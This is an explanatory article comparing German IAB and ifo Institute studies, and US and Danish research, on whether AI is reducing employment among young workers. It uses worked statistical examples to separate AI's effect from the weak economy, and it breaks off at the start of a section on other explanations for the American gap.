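Unemployment figures do not fill these gaps. According to the German government, clearly more unemployed people were looking for engineering and IT jobs in 2025 than a year earlier, and the number rose slightly faster among under-30s. But many university graduates never appear in the unemployment statistics, because they have no claim to unemployment benefit and so little reason to register. A computer science graduate who spends a year applying for jobs may therefore be missing from both the employment and the unemployment figures.

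## Separating AI from the weak economy for workers in their twenties

Young people's full-time employment in Germany fell over the same three years that ChatGPT spread and the economy stagnated. The raw gap of 1.2 percentage points between more and less exposed occupations could therefore reflect AI, the economy or both.

Statisticians call this problem confounding. A third factor, here the weak economy, affects the outcome and is spread unevenly across the groups that researchers compare. If a slump reduced the number of young workers by 3 percent in every occupation, both groups would shrink equally and the gap between them would not change. A slump distorts the comparison only if weak sectors employ a larger share of one group than of the other.

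Germany's slump was uneven across sectors. In spring 2026, the IAB expected employment to fall in industry outside construction, and nearly all additional jobs to come from public services, education and health. A 22-year-old who has just qualified in a metalworking plant therefore faces a different job market from one who has just qualified in a hospital, whatever AI can do. Such differences affect young people most, since they are, according to the IAB, particularly sensitive to the business cycle.

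### Holding the sector constant

Researchers usually separate the effect of AI from that of the weak economy by comparing more and less exposed occupations within the same kind of sector. Suppose 20,000 people in their twenties work full-time, half in each exposure group. The numbers in this table are invented, but the totals match the published falls of 3.8 and 2.6 percent.

| Group | Workers in 2022 | Workers in 2025 | Change |
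|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed, weak sector | 8,000 | 7,664 | −4.2% |
| More exposed, stable sector | 2,000 | 1,956 | −2.2% |
| Less exposed, weak sector | 2,000 | 1,916 | −4.2% |
| Less exposed, stable sector | 8,000 | 7,824 | −2.2% |

The more exposed occupations lost 380 workers and the less exposed ones 260, which gives the raw gap of 1.2 points. Yet within each sector, the two groups did equally well, so AI made no difference in this example. The more exposed occupations fell behind only because 80 percent of their workers were in the weak sector, compared with 20 percent in the less exposed occupations.

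When the gap is the same in both sectors, a simple formula connects it to the raw gap:

raw gap = gap within sectors + (weak-sector share of more exposed workers − weak-sector share of less exposed workers) × extra loss in the weak sector

In the example, this is 1.2 = 0 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 2. The same formula shows what happens if the workers are distributed differently while the raw gap stays at 1.2 points and the weak sector still costs an extra 2 points:

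| Share of more exposed workers in the weak sector | Share of less exposed workers in the weak sector | Gap within sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.2 points |
| 20% | 80% | 2.4 points |

So the weak economy can make AI look more harmful than it is, but it can also hide half of the harm, as in the bottom row. The second case is a real possibility because common measures of exposure put many factory jobs in the less exposed group, and industry has been one of the weak parts of Germany's economy. Determining which case applies requires data on who works where.

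### Estimating both factors together

Four groups fit in a table, but hundreds of occupations do not, and both exposure and economic weakness come in degrees. Researchers therefore usually turn to regression, a method that finds the combination of factors that best fits the observed changes. The IAB reported one association for AI exposure and another for economic weakness, and described both as growing over time. This suggests that it estimated them together, year by year, but it did not publish the model in its release. The following equation illustrates the general form of such a model and is not the IAB's own:

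change in employment = a + b × exposure + c × weakness + remainder

For each occupation, the calculation uses the change in youth employment since 2022, an AI exposure score and a measure of how far the occupation depends on weak sectors. The method chooses a, b and c so that the remainders are as small as possible overall. The number b is the difference in employment that goes with higher AI exposure among occupations that the slump affected equally, and c is the difference that goes with greater dependence on weak sectors among equally exposed occupations. Running the calculation separately for 2023, 2024 and 2025 gives three values of each number, so researchers can see whether an association is growing.

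Suppose the best fit for 2025 is a = −0.5, b = −2 and c = −5. An occupation with an exposure of 0.6 and a weakness of 0.4 would have a predicted change of −0.5 − 1.2 − 2, or −3.7 percent. If its exposure were 0.1, the prediction would be −2.7 percent. The difference of one percentage point comes entirely from exposure.

A regression can remove the effect of the slump only to the extent that its measure of economic weakness captures it. The IAB's release refers to "occupations in economically weakening sectors", so the institute evidently linked occupations to the sectors that employ them. One way to do this is to calculate the share of each occupation's workers in shrinking sectors. If 60 percent of electricians worked in such sectors, the occupation would score 0.6.

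The definition of "weakening" matters even more, and the IAB did not give it in the release. If researchers call a sector weak because it is losing jobs, the regression could attribute job losses caused by AI to the economy. Insurance, for example, would count as a weak sector if insurers replaced thousands of clerks with AI. Output or orders would be a safer measure, since insurers that replace clerks with AI can keep selling just as much insurance.

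### The results for 20- to 29-year-olds

The IAB found that the weak economy was associated with a clear decline in employment, while the association between AI exposure and employment was slight and not statistically significant. Both associations grew stronger over time. In occupations in weakening sectors, young people's employment fell by 4.2 percent between 2022 and 2025.

Oliver Schlenker ranked the weak economy first and thought that AI had probably played a "rather subordinate role" on balance.

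The 4.2 percent is less informative than it looks, because the IAB did not publish the matching figure for other sectors. A rough reconstruction is possible. If the more and less exposed groups were the same size, employment among all young full-time workers fell by 3.2 percent, the average of 3.8 and 2.6. If the 4.2 percent covers part of the same population, the change in the remaining sectors depends on how many young people work in the weakening ones:

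| Share of young workers in weakening sectors | Implied fall in other sectors | Gap between sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.9% | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 2.2% | 2.0 points |
| 75% | 0.2% | 4.0 points |

In all three cases, the gap between weak and other sectors is larger than the 1.2-point gap between more and less exposed occupations. This supports Schlenker's ranking of the two causes, though only barely in the first row.

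The same figures also allow an estimate of AI's share of the fall in young workers' employment. If AI caused the whole raw gap of 1.2 points and did not reduce employment in less exposed occupations, it would have lowered young workers' total employment by 0.6 points, because only half of them are in the more exposed group. That is about a fifth of the 3.2 percent fall. If the slump hid part of AI's effect and the true gap were 2.4 points, AI's share would be nearly two fifths. Most of the fall would still have another cause, so "subordinate" seems a fair description, although two fifths would be a substantial share.

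Schlenker's "on balance" also matters because AI may have eliminated jobs for young people in some occupations and created openings in others, and a small overall figure could be the net result. That is a reason to look at smaller groups, as the institute did.

### Manufacturing and occupations that don't require a degree

In manufacturing and in occupations that do not typically require a degree, higher exposure to AI was associated with falling employment among 20- to 29-year-olds. The IAB considers this a possible warning sign, although non-graduate occupations are less exposed on average.

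Michele Dinelli pointed out that this contrasts with the public debate, which has focused on young graduates' difficulties. Dinelli sees the analyses as a reason to look at non-graduate occupations and manufacturing instead. The analyses do not show that graduates are doing well, since weak graduate hiring could take longer to show up in employment figures.

It may seem odd that an association is negative among non-graduate occupations but barely visible for young workers overall. One possible reason is that graduate occupations pull in the other direction. Another is that the two kinds of occupation differ in ways that flatten the overall pattern, as in this invented example:

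| Occupation | Exposure | Change in youth employment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-graduate, less exposed | 0.2 | −2% |
| Non-graduate, more exposed | 0.4 | −4% |
| Graduate, less exposed | 0.6 | −2% |
| Graduate, more exposed | 0.8 | −4% |

Within both the graduate and the non-graduate group, occupations with 0.2 more exposure lost 2 points more. A straight line through all four occupations ignores this grouping and falls by only 0.4 points for the same increase in exposure, a fifth as much, because graduate occupations are more exposed but did just as well. The IAB did not say in its release whether its overall estimate accounts for the difference between graduate and non-graduate work.

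One of several possible explanations for the warning sign is that AI may reduce the need for new clerks. Factories employ many people who do not work with machines, such as the industrial clerks who handle purchasing, invoices and delivery dates. Among factory jobs that do not require a degree, theirs are some of the most exposed to AI, and much of the work consists of routine text and figures. If AI speeds up this work, a company can take on fewer clerks after their apprenticeship. A young engineer in the same company might use AI for calculations and reports but still have plenty of work that the company cannot hand over to AI. This explanation would fit both findings, even if AI cannot do any production work.

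The slump itself is another possible explanation. Manufacturing includes carmakers, chemical plants and food producers, which did not all suffer equally. If the more exposed young workers were concentrated in the worst-hit branches, their employment would fall faster even if nobody used AI, and a measure of weakness for manufacturing as a whole would not capture this. Companies in trouble may also freeze office hiring before production hiring, because an office can keep working more slowly with too few people, whereas a production line would have to stop.

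Young people's choices could also matter. If fewer school leavers want to train as office clerks, because they prefer university or have heard that AI will take these jobs, employment falls even though employers want to hire. Employment records do not show whether a fall comes from fewer openings or fewer applicants. Data on unfilled training places would help to distinguish the two.

The two warning signs may also partly reflect the same workers. Many young people in manufacturing have vocational qualifications and work in non-graduate occupations, so they count in both subgroups. If 1,000 young industrial clerks lost their jobs, both results would get worse. Because of this overlap, the two results together are weaker evidence than they would be if the subgroups were separate.

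#### The risk of chance findings

The more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely they are to find an association by chance. When there is no true relationship, a test at the usual 5 percent level gives a false alarm one time in 20. For ten independent subgroups, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. For 20, it is about 64 percent. In its release, the IAB named two subgroups with a warning sign but did not say how many it had examined or whether the two associations were statistically significant.

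The difference between two subgroup estimates is even less certain than the estimates themselves. Suppose the estimate is −3 points in manufacturing and −1 point elsewhere, each with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The difference is 2 points with a margin of error of about 3.5, so there may be no difference at all. Finding a significant effect in manufacturing but not elsewhere therefore doesn't show that AI is a problem specific to manufacturing.

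Manufacturing and non-graduate work are broad, obvious categories that a researcher would probably examine anyway, so the IAB is less likely to have found the pattern by searching through dozens of obscure ones. There is also a plausible mechanism. But the IAB was right to write of a "possible" warning sign. Results for 2026 will be a better test than dividing the existing data further, because nobody can have chosen the subgroups to fit the 2026 results.

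### What an insignificant but growing association means

In its answer to the Greens, the government said there was so far no empirical evidence that AI was systematically making it harder to start a career, according to heise online's *Federal Government*. That is accurate, but a lack of evidence does not prove that AI had no effect.

How much a statistically insignificant result rules out depends on its margin of error. Suppose the estimate is a loss of 1 point. With a margin of 1.1 points, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.1, so a small loss is quite likely and a large one very unlikely. With a margin of 6 points, the range runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 5, which rules out very little. Both results are "slightly negative and not significant". The IAB did not give the margin in its release, so readers cannot tell which case is closer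 to its finding.

The results have a margin of error even though the IAB can use records of nearly all employees. Employment in an occupation rises and falls for many reasons, such as a bankruptcy, a new law or a change in which jobs school leavers prefer, and these can affect many of its workers at once. A million workers in 100 occupations therefore provide something closer to 100 observations than to a million.

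A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a study compares 100 occupations, 50 in each exposure group, and youth employment in a typical occupation ends up about 10 points above or below its group's average for reasons unrelated to AI. The standard error of the gap between the groups, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is then √(10²/50 + 10²/50), or 2 points, so only a gap of about 4 points or more would be significant. If AI had really lowered youth employment in the more exposed group by 1.2 points, the study would detect the effect only about 9 percent of the time. Failing to find a significant gap would therefore be very weak evidence that AI had no effect.

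#### Growth over three years

The growth in the association is the more worrying part of the finding, but it does not show that the damage is speeding up, because the IAB's figures measure cumulative changes since 2022. If exposure went with a loss of 0.4 points every year, the total would be 0.4 points in 2023, 0.8 in 2024 and 1.2 in 2025. The association would strengthen each year even though the annual loss stayed the same.

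Chance can also produce such a pattern. If AI had no effect and each year's change were as likely to be up as down, the total would still fall further below zero in all three years with a probability of one in eight, which is too high to rule out coincidence. The three totals are also not independent, because a bad 2023 remains part of the figures for 2024 and 2025.

Still, this growth in the association is what one would expect if AI were having an effect, because few firms used generative AI in 2023 and many more did by 2025. According to the title of a chart that the IAB published in November 2026, the share of establishments using AI has nearly quadrupled since 2024. If the association had been as strong in early 2023 as in 2025, AI would be an unlikely explanation, because hardly any employer could have reorganised its work around the technology that early.

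The weak economy could also explain a disadvantage that grows over time. The decline associated with it grew over the years, so any part of the slump that the measure of weakness missed would have grown too. If that part hit the more exposed occupations harder, their disadvantage would increase each year even without AI. The timing fits both explanations, and it will be possible to tell them apart only when the economy recovers. If young people in more exposed occupations keep falling behind during an upswing, the slump will be a much less convincing explanation.

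### When weak firms adopt AI

All of these methods treat AI and the weak economy as separate causes, but the two can work together. A machine builder whose orders have fallen by a fifth might start using AI to write quotations to save money, and then not replace two young clerks who leave. The company would not have adopted the software without the slump, and it would have had to replace at least one of the clerks without the software. It makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the lost jobs when at least one of the losses required both.

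A regression has to assign the loss somewhere. If companies in weak sectors were the main ones to use AI to save on staff, most of the loss would go with the measure of weakness, and the estimate for AI would look small. Researchers can deal with this by adding a further term to the equation, which multiplies exposure by weakness:

change in employment = a + b × exposure + c × weakness + d × exposure × weakness + remainder

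A negative d means that exposure is associated with larger losses where business is bad. The IAB's finding for manufacturing seems to fit this pattern, since young people in more exposed jobs did worse in a sector that was already struggling. But the finding could equally mean that the researchers had not fully removed the slump's effect from the comparison.

It is uncertain whether weak firms adopt AI sooner than others. The IWH writes that newer technologies spread mainly in larger, more productive and younger firms. Such firms seem less likely to need drastic cost cuts. If AI follows this pattern, the firms that use it are more likely to be growing, and the association between AI use and jobs would make AI's effect on employment look better than it is.

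Generative AI may be an exception to the usual rule that struggling firms are late to adopt technology, because it is easy to start using. The IAB explains that people usually control it with short written instructions. Older kinds of AI required specialist knowledge, organisational changes or additional investment. A company that can't afford a new production system can still pay for a chatbot subscription.

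The best evidence would be individual companies' records of their orders, their use of AI and the age of the people they hire. Researchers could compare two machine builders with the same fall in orders, only one of which uses AI. The comparison would be imperfect, because the company that chose AI may have been planning to cut staff anyway, but it would answer the question much better than comparing occupations. The magazine *manage it* similarly advises managers to analyse business conditions, the use of technology and changes in tasks separately, though this is hard for a company like the machine builder with two missing clerks.

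### "Increasingly affected"

The headline of the IAB's release, that career entrants are "increasingly affected", goes further than this evidence. The association did strengthen, which gives "increasingly" some basis, but "affected" in its ordinary sense is unsupported because a statistically insignificant association is compatible with no effect. The headline also leaves out that the researchers considered the weak economy far more important.

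The institute's opening sentences are more accurate but too long for a headline. They describe an association that is small compared with the role of the weak economy but increasingly negative. The researchers titled their own article "all-clear with reservations", which is short and leaves open whether AI has harmed anyone's start in working life. The ifo Institute was less cautious in November, announcing a "strong effect" of AI on the job prospects of entrants.

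## Why career entrants might be hit first, and the ifo Institute's larger figure

A firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring at once, while dismissing staff takes time and costs money. Newcomers are therefore the first to notice when firms need less labour, whether the reason is AI or a recession. The number of people a firm hires follows from simple arithmetic:

hires = departures + change in the number of staff needed

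Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks. Eight leave each year, and the insurer normally replaces them all. If the insurer needs only 95 clerks because of AI, it hires three people instead of eight. Employment falls by 5 percent and hiring by more than 60 percent, without any layoffs.

Hiring stays this low only while the number of clerks keeps falling. If the insurer still needs 95 clerks the year after, it has to replace everyone who leaves, and hiring returns almost to its old level. A single jump in what AI can do would therefore mainly hurt people who finish their training that year, while steady progress would hold hiring down for much longer.

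### Dismissal law and the value of a contract

German law makes dismissing employees unusually difficult compared with hiring them. The Dismissal Protection Act covers employees who have worked for more than six months in an establishment with more than ten staff. An employer can dismiss them only for reasons relating to them personally, to their conduct or to urgent business needs. The statutory notice period grows with length of service, from four weeks to seven months after 20 years.

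An employer who cuts jobs for business reasons must also consider length of service, age, dependants and severe disability when choosing among comparable employees. A 24-year-old without children is therefore usually dismissed before a 50-year-old with two. Employers can make exceptions, for instance to keep someone with rare skills or to preserve a balanced age structure.

Many young people do not have this protection yet. During a probation period of up to six months, an employer only has to give two weeks' notice. A fixed-term contract simply runs out. An apprenticeship ends when the apprentice passes the final exam, and the firm is then usually free to decide whether to offer a job. Most firms do, but with each new group of apprentices they can save money by making fewer offers, without dismissing anyone.

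Short-time work has a similar effect. Under this scheme, the state replaces part of the wages that employees lose when their firm cuts their hours. Firms can currently use it for up to 24 months. It keeps experienced machinists in their jobs through a slump but does little for a machinist who is still looking for work.

All these rules apply to roofers as much as to software developers. They explain why young people bear a large part of any cut in staff, but not why young people in more exposed occupations would do worse than those in less exposed ones. That would require AI to reduce the demand for beginners in particular.

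### Routine tasks and experience

Beginners usually get the tasks that are easiest to explain and check. A new bookkeeper records invoices, and a junior developer fixes small bugs. AI tends to be good at these tasks because someone can describe them fully in writing and quickly check the result. An experienced bookkeeper also knows which customers always pay late and which will be offended by a reminder. Few companies have written that down, so AI has less to work with.

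The members of the Bundestag who questioned the government about career entry cited an ifo survey in which 14 percent of firms already used AI for tasks that beginners typically do. Another 40 percent expected AI to take over such tasks within three years. Both figures count firms regardless of how much of the work is involved, so a firm where AI drafts the minutes of one weekly meeting counts as much as one where it has replaced half the trainees' work.

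Automating routine tasks also makes training more expensive. Suppose an apprentice costs a company €20,000 a year and does routine work worth €16,000, for a net cost of €4,000 a year. If AI can do half of that work at almost no cost, the apprentice's contribution falls to €8,000 and the net cost triples to €12,000. The company may still train apprentices because it will need skilled workers in five years. But it may instead hope to recruit them from a competitor that kept training, and if enough companies cut training for this reason, there will be too few skilled workers.

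### When AI helps beginners most

On the other hand, there is a good argument that AI should make beginners more attractive to employers if it supplies the knowledge they lack. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study of American customer support by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 14 percent on average, by about a third among novices, and hardly at all among the most experienced staff.

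A gain of that size could change whom a firm wants to hire. Suppose a novice solves 60 percent as many problems as an experienced colleague for 75 percent of the pay. Each problem the novice solves then costs the firm 25 percent more than one the colleague solves. If AI raises the novice's output by a third and leaves the colleague's unchanged, the novice solves 80 percent as many problems, and each one costs about 6 percent less than one the colleague solves.

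Some German employers see this possibility. *Nearly One in Five German Firms Say AI Makes Replacing Academics Easy* (2026), an article from the financial news service boerse-global.de, covers a May 2026 ifo survey of almost 3,000 companies that use AI. Around 19 percent said they could replace graduates with less qualified staff who work with AI. About 15 percent said the same of replacing experienced staff with inexperienced ones. Both kinds of replacement would help a 20-year-old with a new vocational qualification, yet the IAB's warning sign is in occupations that don't require a degree.

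The argument's weakness is that it assumes a person stays involved. In the American study, the AI assistant suggested replies and a human sent them. Once AI can answer most customers by itself, its ability to help novices matters much less. The remaining work is complaints that AI cannot resolve, which firms prefer to give to experienced people. As with software developers, novices also gain only if there is enough demand for their higher output.

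So AI could well help beginners who have a job while making it harder for others to get one. Oliver Schlenker, a co-author of the IAB study, seems to hold a similar view. In his September interview with Lohner, which ntv ran under the tag "Lost generation?", he also explained why beginners should not worry too much about competition from AI and how they can keep up.

### The ifo Institute's indicator

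On 9 November 2026, four weeks after the IAB study, the ifo Institute presented an "early indicator" of AI's effects on jobs. Its researchers compare employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations and relate them to AI exposure. Full-time employment among 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations has fallen by 14 percent since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to Knauth's *Ersetzbar am Arbeitsplatz* (2026), a dpa report on news.de.

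Data entry and word processing top the institute's list of exposed occupations, followed by software developers, bookkeepers, database and network technicians, and authors and journalists. The unexposed occupations are mainly skilled trades and other manual work.

The institute's president, Clemens Fuest, said there was no sign so far of broad job losses due to AI, but that people starting their careers were the first to feel the change. His co-author Oliver Falck sees the fall among entrants as an early warning. In June 2025, when the ifo Institute published its survey of expected job cuts, Fuest expected AI to take a few years to have measurable effects on the labour market. The institute reported a "strong effect" 17 months later.

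The exposed occupations also include managing directors and board members. The researchers found that AI could do a considerable part of their work much faster, but few people expect companies to replace them, and board members would have to make that decision themselves. These jobs matter for the ifo figures because very few young people hold them. Exposed occupations as a whole include many senior people whom AI makes more productive, while the young people in them are more likely to enter data or write simple code.

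#### What the totals for all ages cover

Across all ages, employment since 2022 has grown by 1.8 percent in exposed occupations and fallen by 6.4 percent in unexposed ones. This agrees with the IAB's finding that more exposed occupations did better overall, and the 8.2 percentage-point difference is larger than any the IAB reported.

It is less clear which workers these totals include. *Ersetzbar am Arbeitsplatz* specifies full-time employment for the young but only "employment" for the totals. The ifo Institute also writes that employment remains stable overall. If the two groups together covered all workers and were the same size, total employment would have fallen by 2.3 percent, which is hardly stable. For the total to stay the same, exposed occupations would have to employ 78 percent of all workers:

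0.78 × 1.8 − 0.22 × 6.4 ≈ 0

One explanation is that "overall" refers only to workers of all ages in exposed occupations, where a rise of 1.8 percent counts as stable. Another is that the totals cover only full-time jobs, which can decline while part-time work grows. The comparison may also leave out a third group of occupations, those with moderate exposure. The result has the same direction in all three cases, but the 6.4 percent may not hold for the whole German economy.

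### How 14 percent and 3.8 percent fit together

The two institutes seem to disagree by a wide margin about young people in exposed occupations:

| | IAB | ifo Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | 20 to 29 | 20 to 24 |
| Occupations | More exposed of two groups | Most exposed of 140 occupations |
| Change in full-time employment since 2022 | −3.8% | −14% |

Both percentages simply compare the number of people before and after, so neither separates the effect of AI from that of the weak economy. The IAB separated the two in a further step, and the remaining link with AI exposure was small and not statistically significant. That adjusted result is not comparable with the ifo Institute's 14 percent.

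#### The age band

The ifo Institute's age group is the younger half of the IAB's. Suppose that 20- to 24-year-olds make up a third of the full-time workers in their twenties in more exposed occupations, and that their number fell by 14 percent. They alone would reduce the total by 4.7 percent. If the number of 25- to 29-year-olds rose by 1.3 percent, the group as a whole would shrink by 3.8 percent, exactly what the IAB reported. The required change depends on the assumed share:

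| Share of 20- to 24-year-olds in the group | Their contribution to the total | Change among 25- to 29-year-olds that gives −3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −3.5 points | −0.4% |
| 33% | −4.7 points | +1.3% |
| 40% | −5.6 points | +3.0% |

This calculation is only illustrative, because the two institutes divided the occupations differently. But it shows that the figures can both be right without anything unusual happening to people in their late twenties.

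Employment in a narrower age band also changes faster when hiring changes. If everyone started work at 20 and workers were spread evenly over the ages, people who started in the past three years would make up three fifths of the 20- to 24-year-olds but only three tenths of the 20- to 29-year-olds. The ifo Institute's 14 percent fall in the narrow group would then require about 23 percent fewer newcomers, and the IAB's 3.8 percent fall in the wide group about 13 percent fewer. The implied fall in hiring is therefore less than twice as large for ifo as for the IAB, although ifo's employment figure is nearly four times as large.

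#### Smaller birth cohorts

Fewer young people also means fewer young workers, whatever employers do. Germany's birth statistics give a rough idea of the change:

| Age group | Births behind the group in 2022 | Births behind the group in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 24 | 3.78 million (1998–2002) | 3.55 million (2001–2005) | −6% |
| 25 to 29 | 3.94 million (1993–1997) | 3.93 million (1996–2000) | 0% |
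| 20 to 29 | 7.72 million | 7.48 million | −3% |

By this measure, the ifo Institute's age group shrank by 6 percent and the IAB's by 3 percent. That difference accounts for about three of the ten percentage points between the two headline figures. The decline in the ifo figures is also smaller when measured against births. The number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 14 percent, from 279,000 in 2022 to 239,000. For every 100 births, it fell by about 9 percent, from 7.4 to 6.7.

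Cohort size could matter even more for the IAB's figures, because a 3 percent smaller age group could explain most of the fall in both its groups of occupations. Births are an imperfect guide, though, because immigrants have since joined these age groups, so the number of young adults in Germany has probably fallen less than the table suggests. Cohort size also can't explain why more exposed occupations lost more young workers than less exposed ones, unless young people's choice of occupation changed at the same time.

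#### Later entry into work

People who study for longer start work later, and the ifo Institute's age group, 20 to 24, is very sensitive to this. A graduate who takes her first full-time job on her 23rd birthday spends two years in that group. If she starts six months later, she spends a year and a half in it, a quarter less. In the IAB's age group, the same delay shortens her time from seven years to six and a half, or by 7 percent.

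A delay in starting work can be harmful. A graduate may have added a master's degree because she wanted one, or because she had sent out 80 applications without success. In the second case, AI or the slump may well be the cause, and the ifo Institute's narrow band would show the problem sooner than the IAB's wide one.

Many people with a master's degree are already 25 when they start work, so they are not in the ifo Institute's group. The 239,000 must be mostly people with vocational training or a bachelor's degree. The 14 percent is therefore weak evidence about graduates in general. It fits better with the IAB's suspicion that the first problems may appear in occupations that don't require a degree.

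#### The cut-off for exposure

The IAB's more exposed group is probably much larger than the ifo Institute's. The ifo Institute's 239,000 young workers in the most exposed occupations equal only about 7 percent of the births in their cohorts. Even if only half of that age group worked full-time, the 239,000 would be about one in seven of its full-time workers. Dividing all occupations into two groups would usually put many more people in the more exposed group.

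A change in the most exposed occupations looks smaller when it is measured across a wider group. If 30 of every 100 young workers in the wider group were in the most exposed occupations and their number fell by 14 percent, while the number in other occupations stayed the same, the group would shrink by 4.2 percent. This is close to the IAB's figure even before accounting for the different age bands, so age and cut-off together could more than explain the gap between the studies' figures.

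An effect that grows with exposure would produce this pattern, but so would a crisis in a few occupations that happen to be at the top of the list. Software companies had been hiring heavily before 2022, and a return to normal hiring there would reduce the number of young developers even without AI. Results for each of the 140 occupations would help distinguish between these explanations. If the numbers of young data entry clerks, bookkeepers and journalists had all fallen as much as the number of young developers, the end of the software boom would be a poor explanation.

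#### The missing comparison

To estimate AI's effect from the 14 percent fall, we have to subtract the fall that would have happened anyway. The natural comparison is with 20- to 24-year-olds in unexposed occupations. If their employment fell by 12 percent, the gap is 2 points, not far from the IAB's 1.2, and the ifo headline's "strong effect" is a considerable overstatement. If it fell by 6.4 percent, like employment in those occupations as a whole, the gap is nearly 8 points and the headline is reasonable.

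The contrast between age groups is harder to dismiss. In the ifo figures, employment in exposed occupations rose slightly overall but fell by 14 percent for the youngest age group. An industry-wide drop in demand for bookkeepers or developers would normally have reduced employment at other ages too.

The IAB's figures contain a similar contrast. The gap between more and less exposed occupations was about 7 points less favourable for workers in their twenties than for those in their thirties. This difference is much larger than the 1.2 points in the headlines, and one would expect it if firms had kept their experienced staff and held back on hiring. But the weak economy could produce the same pattern, and part of the contrast could come from workers who have since turned 30.

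The studies therefore disagree less about the facts than their headlines suggest. The ifo Institute looked at the workers and occupations where an effect of AI should appear first and found a large decline. The IAB looked at a broader group, found a small decline and attributed most of it to the economy. Both findings can be true if AI has begun to reduce hiring in a limited number of occupations.

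### Employers' own reasons

Three weeks later, on 1 December, the ifo Institute published a survey, analysed jointly with the job platform Stepstone, that seems to contradict its own indicator. *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026) reports that 29 percent of HR managers in Germany were hiring no career entrants. Only 4 percent of those managers named AI and automation as a reason. The most common reason was that they needed no staff (38 percent), followed by cost pressure.

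| Group | Share of managers hiring no entrants | Share of all HR managers |
|---|---|---|
| Needed no staff | 38% | 11% |
| Named AI and automation | 4% | 1.2% |

Christina Langer, an economist who works for both the ifo Institute and Stepstone, concluded that AI alone cannot explain the difficulties of starting a career. The survey supports this, because many more managers would presumably have noticed if AI were the main reason firms had stopped hiring beginners.

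But a firm that answers "we need no staff" may need none because of AI. For example, software might now record the invoices in an accounts department where a clerk is about to retire. The remaining staff can manage the work, so the department never asks for a replacement. The HR manager sees no vacancy and truthfully answers that the firm needs no staff, perhaps without knowing what the software does. If AI were behind one in ten of the answers in that category, its share would roughly double, from 4 percent to almost 8, but it would still be a minor reason.

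The answers also come only from managers who hire no entrants at all. A company that used to take on ten trainees a year and now takes on five because of AI is not among the 29 percent. Large companies are the most likely to use AI and the least likely to stop hiring beginners entirely, so this alone could cause the survey to miss much of AI's effect.

Managers may also prefer some explanations to others. Blaming AI can make a company look modern to investors but heartless to its staff, and it is hard to guess which matters more to managers. A lack of orders is easier to admit in a bad year, when every competitor has the same problem.

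The 29 percent is difficult to interpret without an earlier figure. The release's title describes managers as "no longer" hiring beginners, but many small firms take on a young person only once every few years. A rise from 25 percent in 2022 would be a small change, whereas a rise from 10 percent would be a large deterioration.

Firms mention AI much more often when asked about the future. Euro Security's *AI is transforming workforce planning* (2026), an article on a security trade site, reports a June ifo survey in which about half of companies considered job cuts through AI possible. The companies saw the greatest risk in standardised, administrative and data-processing work. A company can call job cuts possible without expecting them, and saying so commits it to nothing. The reason it gives for a decision it has already taken is better evidence, even with all the problems above.

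The survey's 4 percent also conflicts less with the indicator's 14 percent than it seems to, because the survey covers hiring in all occupations and the 14 percent covers only the most exposed ones. If those occupations took in one in ten career entrants and AI had reduced hiring there by 15 percent, entry-level hiring in Germany as a whole would be only 1.5 percent lower. That is close to the 1.2 percent of HR managers who hired no beginners and gave AI as a reason, although the first figure is a share of jobs and the second a share of managers. A 15 percent drop in openings would be serious for a 22-year-old bookkeeper but would barely show in a survey of HR managers from every kind of company.

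## What studies in other countries found

Researchers in the United States and Denmark have data that the German studies lack. An American team with monthly payroll records up to June 2026 found a large gap for young workers in exposed occupations. A Danish team with data on which workers and employers actually use AI found that using it had made almost no difference to jobs or pay.

### Payroll records from the United States

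Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published *Canaries in the Coal Mine* in August 2025 and updated it a year later. Their data come from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They follow a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives them 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They rank occupations by Eloundou's exposure score and divide them into fifths.

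Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers who had been in exposed occupations, there were now 89. There would have been 110 if these occupations had kept pace with the rest, so the shortfall is 19 percent:

(110 − 89) / 110 ≈ 0.19

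The study's headline figure is a shortfall of 19 percent. Nearly half of it comes from growth in other occupations, so it does not mean that 19 percent of jobs were lost. The shortfall was 15 percent when the data ended in July 2025, so it has widened.

As in Germany, employment looks healthy when all ages are counted together. It grew by about 6 percent across the firms and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no gap comparable to that of young workers.

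The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in both groups, and by at least as much in the exposed group. American employers also hired fewer newcomers, even though they can usually dismiss staff far more easily than German employers can. German dismissal law may strengthen this pattern but evidently isn't necessary for it.

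The study's best evidence that AI plays a part in falling youth employment comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. The Stanford team separated occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to the AI (automation) from those in which they mostly work with it (augmentation). Youth employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in automation, a standard deviation being a measure of how much occupations typically differ. It did not fall in the same way where augmentation was common. There is no obvious reason why an economic downturn would affect the two groups differently.

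#### Comparing workers in the same firm

Earlier versions of the study led with a different number, which came from comparing young workers within the same firm. This is like the within-sector comparison for Germany, but on a finer scale. If a struggling software company cuts exposed and other jobs by the same percentage, the comparison shows no gap there, even though most of the lost jobs are exposed ones.

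With this method, the Stanford team estimated a relative decline of 13 percent in data up to July 2025 and 16 percent in data up to September. In the latest version, the within-firm results still point to a decline, but their precision varies with the firms included. They also changed more than the simple comparison did when the team improved its matching of occupations and filled in missing job titles. The team now leads with the 19 percent decline from the simple comparison, which is easier to check because it requires no statistical model. Unlike the within-firm estimates, that figure does not remove the effect of a bad year at particular firms.

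### Other explanations for the American gap

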